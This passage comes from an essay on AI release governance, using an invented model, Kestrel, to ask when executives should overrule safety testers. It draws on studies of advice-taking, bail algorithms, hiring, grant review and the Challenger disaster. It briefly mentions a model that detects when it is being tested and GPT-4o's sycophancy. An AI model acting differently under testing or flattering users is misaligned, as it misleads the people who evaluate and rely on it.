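Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This may not apply to AI companies, where someone above the testers nearly always has a veto, because in this kind of model the specialists know the answer and only their aims are in doubt. The earlier numerical case for a second review depended on specialists missing things.

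Delegation also looks worse when the specialists choose what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) point out that experts who will make the decision learn whatever helps with their own aims, but experts who have to persuade someone else know that person will discount advice based on such research. They may therefore look for information useful to both. When they do, asking for advice works better than delegating. Kestrel's testers, for instance, might test the version that vetted laboratories will get, because they know the chief executive will ask about it.

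### Too much weight on one's own opinion

Even a chief executive who trusts the testers may not move far enough toward their view. Psychologists study this by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's and letting them revise. They then calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give less weight to advice than to their own opinion. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but can't see the adviser's.

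*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 37% of the way toward the advice when they had no particular information about the adviser, 32% when the adviser sounded poor, and 48% when the adviser sounded good. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, each should move 50% of the way toward the other's estimate.

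People usually move about 48% of the way toward a good adviser's estimate, but a reviewer who knows less than the adviser should move further. Suppose the errors of Kestrel's chief executive are typically twice as large as the testers' errors and independent of them. The most accurate weighted average then gives the testers' estimate 80% of the weight. Before reading the report, the chief executive expected Kestrel to pass 50% of the tasks, based on the previous model. The testers' corrected estimate is 63%. Moving 80% of the way gives 60.4%, just over the 60% that indicates the capability threshold. Moving the usual 48% gives about 56%, which would wrongly place Kestrel below the threshold.

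People may give an expert's advice too little weight even when they know who the expert is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. The researchers calculated the best possible answer from the information each person had. Participants relied more on better advisers, but they still gave their own judgment too much weight, even when told their own accuracy and the adviser's. They lost the most accuracy with the better advisers. Office politics can't explain this, because no colleagues were involved.

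*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier experiments in which people gave the least weight to advice that was furthest from their first estimate. This is sensible up to a point, because an extreme estimate is more likely to be wrong. But a company most needs its testers' warnings when nobody expected them. Adding advisers may not help much either. According to Yaniv (2012), people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two or eight.

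Power seems to make the problem somewhat worse. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), by See, Morrison and colleagues, reports four studies of this. In the largest experiment, 254 adults looked at photos of three jars of coins and estimated how much money each held. Each participant then wrote about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or what they had recently eaten. They were then shown another person's estimates, which were the correct answers to the nearest dollar.

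People who had written about having power moved 19% of the way toward those answers, compared with 28% for those who had written about lacking power and 26% for those who had described their meals. The first group was also more confident, although its initial estimates were no better.

A second experiment tested whether this harmed accuracy by having 126 students estimate the tuition fees of seven universities with real, imperfect advice. The high-power group moved 19% toward the advice and the low-power group 25%. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The more convincing evidence is that averaging their own estimates with their adviser's would have reduced the average error by $1,542 in the high-power group and $498 in the low-power group.

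See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, along with their coworkers. Those who reported having more power at work were rated slightly lower on taking advice, but only after the researchers adjusted for things like gender and how good a leader the person seemed. The raw correlation was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. A smaller study of 63 students found a stronger relationship.

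Writing about power for a few minutes is very different from running a company, and none of these studies involved a yes-or-no decision such as a release. The effect is also modest. Power reduced the advisers' influence by six to nine percentage points, but even the people who felt powerless ignored about three-quarters of the advice. Whether a reviewer is an executive may matter less than whether they formed an opinion before the testers arrived.

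That complicates the earlier advice to collect a reviewer's view before they hear the specialists' conclusion, because reviewers may find it harder to give up a view they have already committed to.

### Reputations on both sides

Some reviewers overrule advice to look capable. The economist Gilat Levy analyzed this motive in 2004, in work on what she called "anti-herding". Capable decision-makers have good information of their own, so contradicting advisers suggests that a decision-maker knows something. Agreeing does little for their reputation, because someone with nothing to add could do the same. In Levy's model, people who want to seem capable contradict advice too often, and some don't ask for it even when it's free. Advisers who expect this may slant their recommendations, even if they care only about getting the decision right.

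Suppose Kestrel's testers clear the model, and an executive who started last month must decide whether to release it. Demanding three more weeks of tests would look more like leadership than approving the release, which would seem a formality. A veto is also a fairly safe way to appear independent, because nobody finds out what the model would have done if released.

Concern for reputation can also lead an executive to defer to the testers. If the decision turns out to be wrong, an executive who followed their advice can share the blame, while one who overruled them can't. Executives may therefore defer too much when they have a lot to lose and too little when they have a lot to prove. It isn't clear that overruling people impresses colleagues. In the survey by See and colleagues, coworkers' ratings of how well someone leads and how much they take advice had a correlation of 0.57, though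 people may rate colleagues they like highly on everything.

A reviewer may also reject advice because of the specialist's reputation. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. A tester who delayed a launch last year over a false alarm may struggle to get reviewers to listen this year.

Some of this is good reasoning, even though it looks unfair. Suppose the chief executive thinks the testers are equally likely to be steady, objecting to 20% of safe models, or jumpy, objecting to 50% of them. One false alarm raises the chance that they are jumpy from 50% to 71%. The testers must then correctly clear two safe models to bring it back to about 50%. A false alarm counts for more than a correct clearance because steady testers rarely raise one, whereas even jumpy testers clear half the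 safe models. The chief executive goes wrong by treating one false alarm as proof that the testers are jumpy.

### Committees that discuss what everyone knows

A committee can reject a specialist's evidence without anyone objecting to it. Suppose three members all know that Kestrel scored under the threshold and that the previous model caused no trouble. Each member also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. The tester knows about the abandoned tasks, the red-teamer knows that the safeguards weaken in long conversations, and the lawyer knows that some customers will be able to retrain the model. Each member has two reasons to release and one to wait, so all three would vote to release, even though together they have three reasons to wait and only two to release. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with the same structure, about three people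 deciding whether a suspect is guilty.

Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985 to study how groups pool information, according to *Consilience* (2026). Discussion may not solve the problem, because groups spend much more time on facts that everyone knows. This is partly due to chance. If each of five members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five has an 83% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also repeat shared facts more often, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

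Panels of experts can also focus on what all their members understand. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members come from different fields and end up discussing the applicant's track record. A release committee might similarly spend its meeting on the benchmark score.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split up among members than when everyone had all of it. That figure probably overstates the danger for a real committee. Researchers design these tasks so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, whereas the facts everyone knows about a model will often point to the right one. Replacing the committee with AI agents wouldn't automatically help, since *Consilience*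 reports that groups of language models fail in many of the same ways.

### What overruling does to the specialists

Frequent overruling can also make the next round of advice worse. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive with too many decisions to study any closely will usually accept the testers' recommendation, which gives the testers real authority without formal authority.

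In Aghion and Tirole's model, specialists investigate until a little more effort costs them as much as they expect to gain from it:

(1 − *E*) × *b* = marginal cost of effort

Here *b* is what the specialists gain from getting the outcome they prefer, and *E* is the chance that their superior learns enough to choose without them. If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, testers who would find the answer 80% of the time when their superior always relies on them will find it only 40% of the time when the superior decides without them half the time. Even testers who care deeply about preventing a catastrophe, and so have a high *b*, have less reason to work through the weekend if the result may not count.

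The superior in this model overrules people only after learning the facts, so the company gets something in return for the lost effort. A reviewer who overrules on a hunch may discourage the testers just as much and give the company less in return.

Closer supervision can discourage people, but Aghion and Tirole note that it improves behavior when everyone knows in advance what counts as doing the job badly. Asking whether the testers ran all 400 tasks should make them more careful, while replacing their conclusion may make them less careful. If the specialists' aims differ greatly from the executive's, they may also withhold background information that would help the executive investigate, because a better-informed executive is more likely to overrule them.

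Stein reaches a more hopeful conclusion about evidence that specialists *can* document. If people who lack the final say can win arguments with good evidence, they may work harder to produce it. But they may also put too much effort into documentation at the expense of learning things that are hard to write down. Kestrel's testers might run another benchmark because it gives a clean number, when a week of unstructured probing would teach them more. If the committee trusted only numbers, the testers would over time form fewer of the impressions that they can't quantify.

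Specialists may also relax because somebody else will check their work. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure, partly because each guard counts on the others. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes the broader pattern of *social loafing*, in which people make less effort in a group, typically when nobody could single them out for blame. At a release meeting, the testers may count on the committee, while the committee may assume that the testers would have spoken up if they were worried.

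If testers stop trying because their work doesn't count, their effort should fall after the committee overrules them, but if they are relying on the committee, their effort should fall as soon as it exists, even if it never overrules anyone. Neither Aghion and Tirole nor Sagan studied AI evaluators, so it's an open question which effect is larger at an AI company, or whether either is large.

### Good reasons to overrule a specialist

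Specialists can be too close to a project to judge it well. If the team that spent six months building Kestrel's misuse filter also tests it, the team will probably try the attacks it had in mind when it designed the filter. A chief executive who learns that nobody else has tried to break the filter has a good reason to block the release, even without knowing anything about filters. But the chief executive may be just as biased by wanting to keep the launch date.

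Specialists who each review a single risk can give reasonable advice that adds up to a bad policy. Suppose five teams review every model for different dangers, and each wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones. If their errors are independent, at least one team will object to 41% of safe models. A company that let any objection block a release would block all of those, so someone has to be able to overrule a specialist. That person should still have an answer to the particular objection, because the fact that at least one team often objects doesn't show whether this objection is right.

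A group of specialists can also share a blind spot. If all of Kestrel's testers used the same software to let the model browse and run code, agreement among ten of them isn't much stronger evidence than one tester's opinion. An executive who knows that outside developers got far more out of the previous model with better tools can reasonably doubt the testers if they clear the new one. People tend to give eight opinions little more weight than two, and that habit works rather well when the opinions all depend on the same tools.

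Finally, some advice includes a judgment that isn't the specialists' to make. Specialists might estimate a 2% chance that a model helps someone cause serious harm, but whether to release it also depends on what the release is worth, who would benefit and how much risk is tolerable. A chief executive can accept the 2% estimate and still disagree with a recommendation not to release the model. It would be much less defensible to lower the estimate to 0.2% because they dislike the recommendation.

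The chief executive may still be the wrong person to weigh those costs, because the company collects most of the revenue from a release while people outside it would suffer most of the harm. An executive who says that testers ignore the benefits may be right, but may also be counting benefits to the company that the public has no reason to care about.

### How to tell a sound override from a biased one

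A sound override is based on something the specialists didn't know, got wrong or had no authority to decide. The reviewer can say what it is, and the specialists can check it. If Kestrel's testers hear about the fifty vetted laboratories and agree that this limit removes most of their worry, the override was probably sound. If they say they already allowed for it, the reviewer needs a better reason.

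It also helps to ask whether the reviewer would have accepted the same evidence for the opposite result. The chief executive might dismiss the testers' objection because 400 tasks are too few to show anything. If the chief executive would have accepted the same 400 tasks had the testers cleared the model, the objection is to the testers' conclusion rather than to the amount of evidence.

Other observations can point to a particular cause:

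| Suspected cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The summary lost the evidence | The reviewer changes their mind after an hour with the transcripts |
| Distrust of the specialists' motives | The reviewer accepts the same finding from someone with no stake in the decision |
| Too much weight on their own opinion | Their estimate barely moves from the one they wrote down earlier, even when the specialists have a much better record |
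| Wanting to look able | They overrule less often when nobody will know who decided |
| Discussing only shared facts | The minutes leave out the finding that only one specialist had |

None of these is conclusive. Distrust may be justified, for example, if the specialists' bonuses depend on the launch.

A single case may never be clear, but a company with enough cases could check whether a reviewer's opinion adds anything to the specialists'. It would look at all the models the specialists objected to and see whether those the reviewer liked turned out to be safe more often than the rest. In the earlier worked example, 34% of those the reviewer liked were unsafe, compared with 64% of the others. If the reviewer's opinion added nothing, the two figures would be about the same.

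To run this check, the company would have to keep testing models after deciding not to release them. Even a reviewer who passed the check could be wrong to overrule the expert, since a 34% risk is more than most companies should accept.

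## What happens when people override better-informed judgments?

Nobody seems to have checked how overrides by an AI company's reviewers turned out. Researchers have studied similar overrides in app funding, hiring, bail and sales forecasting, where there are thousands of decisions and their outcomes can often be checked. Overriding a recommendation tended to help when people knew something specific that the recommendation had left out, and mostly added mistakes when they didn't.

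In several of these studies, people overrode a test or an algorithm rather than another person. A bail algorithm predicts better than a judge on average, but it isn't better informed in the usual sense, because the judge can see everything it uses and more.

### An accelerator that added a layer of screening

The study that comes closest to an AI approval chain, *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors*, follows AppCampus, a program that Microsoft, Nokia and Finland's Aalto University set up in 2012. The program gave developers €20,000 to €70,000 to make apps for Windows Phone. The researchers conducted 126 interviews over two and a half years and traced what became of 3,580 submissions, including the rejected ones.

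AppCampus changed its selection process twice. At first, a board of four people discussed each idea and voted. When the board couldn't keep up, individual staff members made the decisions and the chief executive reviewed them. In December 2013, AppCampus mostly stopped taking open applications and added an earlier round of selection. Microsoft's local partners invited about ten teams at a time to two-day camps and put forward the best one to three. Those teams' written submissions went to the staff and the chief executive as before. By then, the staff were also giving much more weight to whether a team had already made a successful app.

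Most organizations never learn what happened to the ideas they turned down. Years after the decisions, research assistants searched app stores, developers' websites, social media and archived web pages to trace what became of the submissions. The researchers counted a funded app as a mistake if it never came out or got fewer than 10,000 downloads, and a rejection as a mistake if the team went ahead anyway and the app passed 500,000 downloads. Pairs of assistants coded 242 submissions independently and disagreed on fewer than 6%.

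| | Board of four | Individual staff | Camps, then staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,774 | 1,137 | 669 |
| Funded | 143 | 100 | 184 |
| Funded apps that failed | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Funded apps that passed 500,000 downloads | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Rejected apps that passed 500,000 downloads | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

More of the funded apps became popular after AppCampus added the extra screening than ever before, but the submissions had improved too. After allowing for this, the researchers found that AppCampus had become worse at choosing among them. Funded apps were about 13 percentage points less likely to fail than rejected ones under the first two systems, but only 8 points less likely under the third. The funded apps' advantage in passing 500,000 downloads fell from 3.8 points to 0.4.

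This differs from the simple arithmetic of approval chains, in which adding a required approval should at least let fewer bad projects through. One likely reason is that every layer judged teams by their track record. A team without one had to overcome the same objection several times, although past success was a weaker guide than AppCampus assumed, because some of it had been luck. Under the third system, AppCampus rejected 12 apps that later succeeded, five of them for lack of a track record. Under the first system, it rejected six such apps, none for that reason. Developers with a track record could also get money elsewhere, and the researchers suspect that some kept their best ideas for the iPhone and Android.

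AppCampus also had something like a blocking veto. A steering board, with members from Microsoft, Nokia and Aalto and one independent entrepreneur, could reject ideas that the selectors wanted to fund. The steering board turned down 3 of the 26 rejected apps that later passed 500,000 downloads. The investment board had proposed two of those as exceptions to a rule against apps adapted from other platforms. The researchers don't report how many bad ideas the steering board stopped, so these rejections don't show whether its veto did more harm than good.

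The researchers looked for signs that staff relaxed because somebody else had already screened the teams, and found none. The average written evaluation was about 21 words under the first system and 44 under the third. Length is only a rough measure of effort, but the increase counts against the worry that a second check always makes people careless.

The study has serious limits, so it is better evidence that extra layers can fail than that they usually do. AppCampus changed its criteria and its layers at nearly the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The results for popular apps rest on a few dozen cases. Teams eliminated at the camps apparently never filed a submission, so the error counts leave out good ideas lost there.

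### Managers who hired against a test

Hiring decisions are a more direct test of overriding. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; journal version 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that new hires stayed about 15% longer after firms introduced a hiring test. But among managers with similar applicant pools, hires left sooner under those who overrode the test more often. The study measured time in the job because training took several weeks and the median worker stayed only 99 days.

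Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information it lacks. That seems right about managers in general. But the comparison is between managers' overall records, so it can't show that any particular exception was a mistake. It also measures how long hires stayed in the job, which isn't the same as how well they did it.

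### Judges who departed from risk scores

Poor judgment and caution are easy to confuse. A judge who detains more people than an algorithm recommends may predict just as well as the algorithm but be less willing to take risks. The same is true of a chief executive who blocks more models than the testers would.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received a score for each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

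Nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by deciding at random.

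These findings held when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, so the weaker judges don't seem to have just been concentrating on preventing the worst outcomes. But the estimates depend heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the same records would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

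### Forecasters and lenders

People who adjust sales forecasts have a better record. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners adjusted software forecasts to allow for exceptional circumstances. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

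Large changes tended to help, while small ones often did harm, probably because planners made large changes when they had definite news, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they felt they ought to do something. An earlier report on the same four companies, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), described the amount of adjusting as excessive.

Fildes and colleagues also found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it was, and more likely to move it in the wrong direction. They interpret this as optimism. An executive who wants to launch a model might show the same bias by slightly lowering the testers' estimate of its risk. But a sales planner sees the actual sales soon afterwards, and so can notice the bias.

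Bank lending is closer to an approval chain, because the overruled judgment belongs to a person. In 2009, José Liberti and Atif Mian published a study of business loans at a large bank in Argentina, where a loan officer gathered the information and a more senior officer often made the decision. Decisions made higher in the hierarchy depended less on the loan officer's subjective assessments and more on objective figures, such as those in the firm's accounts. This shift was smaller when the two officers had dealt with each other often.

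That fits the theory that senior people discount evidence they can't check. But Liberti and Mian's main result is about what senior officers relied on, not whether the bank made better loans. If the loan officers' impressions were poor, ignoring them may have been sensible.

### The people who override well

Angelova and colleagues found that the skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and in similar cases. The two groups also had similar politics, demographics and years of experience. Some of the skilled judges were strict and some were lenient. The one notable difference was that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. So a company probably couldn't find its best later reviewer by choosing the most senior person, or the one who overrules least.

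These judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money for bail. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to things that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

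The weaker judges also overreacted to other cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. This did not detectably improve how released defendants behaved. An AI executive might make the same mistake by blocking a cleared model the week after an unrelated scandal at another company.

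The evidence that some judges are skilled is stronger than the evidence about what those judges knew, which Angelova and colleagues call suggestive. People don't always know what drives their decisions, so a survey may not reveal it.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found another example of useful overriding at a child-abuse hotline, where call workers used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases. They had heard the caller's account and could check the score against it. An executive who receives only the test score has nothing to check it against, however alert they are.

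Extra information can also help people benefit from a recommendation. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which seeing an algorithm's predictions didn't improve radiologists' accuracy on average unless they also got contextual information about the patient.

Reviewers can follow a recommendation without finding it convincing. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This fits the idea that judges had less to fear from a mistake if they could point to the recommendation. A chief executive with the testers' written clearance could likewise point to it if a release went wrong.

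### Grant reviewers who saw other people's scores

Reviewers in an approval chain often learn what others concluded before giving their own view. In *Conservatism Gets Funded*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects experts by intervening in two real competitions for medical research grants. They recruited 369 evaluators, mostly medical school faculty, to score 97 proposals.

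After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could change their own. The researchers had invented these scores and assigned them partly at random. They also varied whether the other reviewers supposedly came from the evaluator's own field or a different one. Everyone was anonymous, so nobody could win favor by agreeing.

Compared with evaluators who saw scores around their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by about 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. The scales ran to 8 points in one competition and 9 in the other. It made no detectable difference whether the other reviewers were from the evaluator's field, although an expert's score should presumably count for more.

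The gap between reactions to bad and good news may be smaller than this suggests. Someone who starts with an 8 can't see scores much higher than their own, so the fairest comparison uses only people who began in the middle of the scale. In the simplest analysis, their scores fell by 0.63 points after bad news and rose by 0.56 after good news. Adjusting for the exact starting score widens the gap, to 0.66 against 0.50. People probably do react more to criticism, but how much more depends on the analysis.

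*Social Influence among Experts*, an earlier working paper on the first competition by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reported that evaluators revised their scores 47% of the time. They lowered very good scores in 64% of cases but raised very bad ones in only 24%. The most highly cited scientists changed their scores 24% less often than others, so their first opinions counted for more than everyone else's after revisions.

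Evaluators' comments in the second competition help explain why they were less likely to change low scores than high ones. Evaluators who saw lower scores than their own usually went back to look for flaws. One who had given a proposal a 5 saw scores of 1–3 and cut the score to 3, explaining that the applicants hadn't controlled for a factor that could distort their results. That flaw may well have been real, even though the scores that prompted the search were invented. Evaluators who saw higher scores were more likely to write that they were confident in their first judgment. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists associate criticism with expertise and worry about seeming too lenient.

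Revisions like these could change who gets funded. Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match what the real reviewers thought. Evaluators lowered 25% of these scores and raised 9%. Under the revised scores, 4 of the 10 winning proposals in one competition and 2 of the 5 in the other would have lost their places. Evaluators also agreed with each other more after seeing the invented scores, so members of a release committee who come to agree after sharing their ratings may not have learned anything.

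Neither paper follows the research that came out of the proposals, so it is unclear whether the changes made the awards better or worse. If release committees behave the same way, one objection might prompt everyone to look for problems with a model, while one favorable rating would have much less effect, so committees would lean toward blocking. But unlike grant reviewers, who lose nothing when a proposal fails, everyone on a release committee works for a company that wants to sell the model.

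### New ideas, familiar people and biased experts

In large firms, reviewers often have to judge work outside their field, and they can depend on specialists even when they have the final say. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) studied panels that choose research projects at a multinational engineering consultancy. One panel member, an electrical engineer, said that for structural engineering he was "very influenced by who's commented on it".

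Criscuolo and colleagues argue that such panels give the largest share of the requested money to moderately novel projects, because a project with nothing new seems pointless and a very new one is hard to understand. They expected panels to be more open to novelty when they had more varied expertise, when they weren't overworked, and when the idea came from colleagues in the same office. But a later paper, *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, reports that the 2017 study found that panels tended to reject novel ideas from people they knew.

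The later paper also found that panels were less likely to fund a project if they had funded the previous one. The order was random, so differences in quality don't explain this, and the effect was stronger later in a meeting. A release committee with one model on its agenda avoids that problem. It might still have trouble with an unfamiliar kind of finding, such as a sign that a model can detect when someone is testing it, but this is a guess because a new warning is rather different from a new project.

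A 2017 paper by Danielle Li, who also worked on the hiring study, complicates the case for companies leaving decisions to specialists. Li studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health and counted reviewers as close to an application if they had cited the applicant's earlier work. She judged the quality of applications, including those the agency didn't fund, by later publications on the same topic.

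Li found that reviewers were better at telling good applications from bad ones in their own area, but were also biased in its favor. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders might have made funding decisions worse. The people who built the misuse filter for Kestrel, the invented model from earlier, may be in a similar position. They may well overrate the filter, but a reviewer who excludes them for that reason would lose the people who know the most about how it could fail.

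### How far do these results apply to AI releases?

| Setting | Whose judgment did people override? | When could anyone see the result? | How well does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App funding | Mainly the selectors', when the steering board used its veto | Years later | Fairly well for approval chains whose stages all rely on the same evidence |
| Hiring | A test's | Within months | Weakly, because AI tests haven't been checked against outcomes in this way |
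| Bail | An algorithm's | Before the case ended, but only for people released | Well as a warning about hunches, poorly as an estimate of how often executives are wrong |
| Sales forecasts | A computer program's | Soon after the forecast period | Best for common faults that show up quickly |
| Bank loans | A loan officer's | Not needed for the main finding | Fairly well, since testers also report impressions upward |
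| Grant scores | The evaluators' own | Nobody tracked it | Fairly well for committees that share ratings before discussing reasons |

The hiring, bail and forecasting studies all involve overriding a machine, which matters in three ways. First, a risk score can't take in new information. A judge who learns that a defendant is getting treatment for addiction can use that fact only by overriding the score. A chief executive who knows that only vetted laboratories will get a model can tell the testers and ask whether it changes their view. An AI company should therefore need fewer overrides than a court.

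Second, most of the judges did worse than the algorithm even though they had more information. AI executives usually have less information about a model than its testers, so they might do even worse.

The third difference favors the executives. The city had tested its algorithm against the known behavior of past defendants. AI specialists who estimate the chance of a catastrophe have no comparable record, and some may be much less reliable than a bail algorithm. Although the studies give executives good reason to distrust their own hunches, they don't show how much executives should trust the specialists' estimates.

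The small number of releases makes it very hard to tell who overrides well. If an executive has overruled the testers ten times and was right seven times, that is weak evidence of skill, because somebody guessing at random would do at least as well about one time in six. The bail researchers could identify skilled judges because the court assigned each judge many cases almost at random, whereas no AI company assigns models to executives that way.

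A good record is even less informative when harms are rare. Suppose an executive estimates the risk of disaster at 0.1% per release and the specialists estimate it at 1%. If both estimates start out equally likely to be right, 20 releases without a disaster shift the odds to only about 55 to 45 in the executive's favor. It would take roughly 250 such releases to reach ten to one.

The AppCampus researchers could identify wrongful rejections because rejected developers were free to release their apps anyway. For a blocked AI model, the closest evidence of what would have happened is a rival's release of a similar model, but the rival's safeguards and customers may differ.

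The more harmful error may also be different for AI. AppCampus risked at most €70,000 on a bad app but could lose far more by rejecting a hit. Under each of its three systems, the most popular rejected app got at least 40% as many downloads as all the funded apps combined. With AI, the largest losses may come from a release, so a review layer that wrongly rejects many good projects could be a bad idea for an app fund but reasonable for a dangerous model. A layer that also lets more bad projects through, as AppCampus's seems to have done given the ideas it received, would be harder to defend anywhere. Drug regulators and accident investigators deal with harms closer to the ones AI companies worry about, though they have fewer cases to count.

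These studies apply best to ordinary faults that show up quickly, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. A company that updates its models every few months could record each tester's doubts and each override, then compare them with what users experienced. After a few years it might know which reviewers were good at overruling testers about a model's personality, but it wouldn't know whether to trust them to overrule a virologist.

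## What do overruled engineers and drug reviewers show?

In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger the morning after engineers advised against it, and all seven people on board died. The case is unusually well documented because the Presidential Commission on the accident questioned almost everyone involved within weeks. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), senior officials go against expert advice often enough for researchers to count the cases, and reviewers' objections often become public. The harms at stake in both settings are closer to those that AI companies worry about than the harms in the studies of hiring and bail are.

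### What the engineers knew about the cold

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. NASA had never launched with O-rings colder than 53°F.

The flight at 53°F a year earlier had already worried the engineers. Gas had blown past the first O-ring on both boosters and left the grease behind it jet-black. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the parts, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that sealing a joint with cold rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

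Pressure bent the joint open just after ignition, so the O-rings had to seal quickly. Thiokol had told NASA in August 1985 that the second O-ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds but had only a slight chance of doing so after 330. If cold made the first ring slow to seal, the second might no longer be able to seal when it was needed.

The engineers' evidence was inconclusive, though, because gas had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly said the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

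Better use of the data would have helped him. That night, the managers looked at temperature only for the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights. O-rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

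That figure slightly overstates the chart's usefulness, since the investigators already knew what they were looking for. All four cold flights had also landed safely, so the chart couldn't show that a colder joint would fail. But it would have countered NASA's main criticism, that temperature didn't seem to matter. The forecast was also far colder than anything in the data. According to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives, Thiokol later calculated that the failed joint had been at 16°F.

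### How "don't launch" became "launch"

At 8:45 that evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the NASA center that managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice.

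Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful ones. He had reason to question the proposed 53°F minimum. The engineers had chosen it because it was the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and they had no evidence that 50°F was dangerous. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature he understood the motor to be qualified for. The argument over the exact limit drew attention away from the forecast, which was well below both figures.

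Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, with a sketch and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen, and that the second would seal if the first failed. When the call resumed, NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

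Lund later told the Presidential Commission that he normally had to convince NASA that the motor was ready to fly. That night he felt he had to prove it wasn't, and he couldn't. That standard was impossible to meet. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the six joints held even in that cold. An engineer who had "proved" that the seals would fail would have been wrong about five of them.

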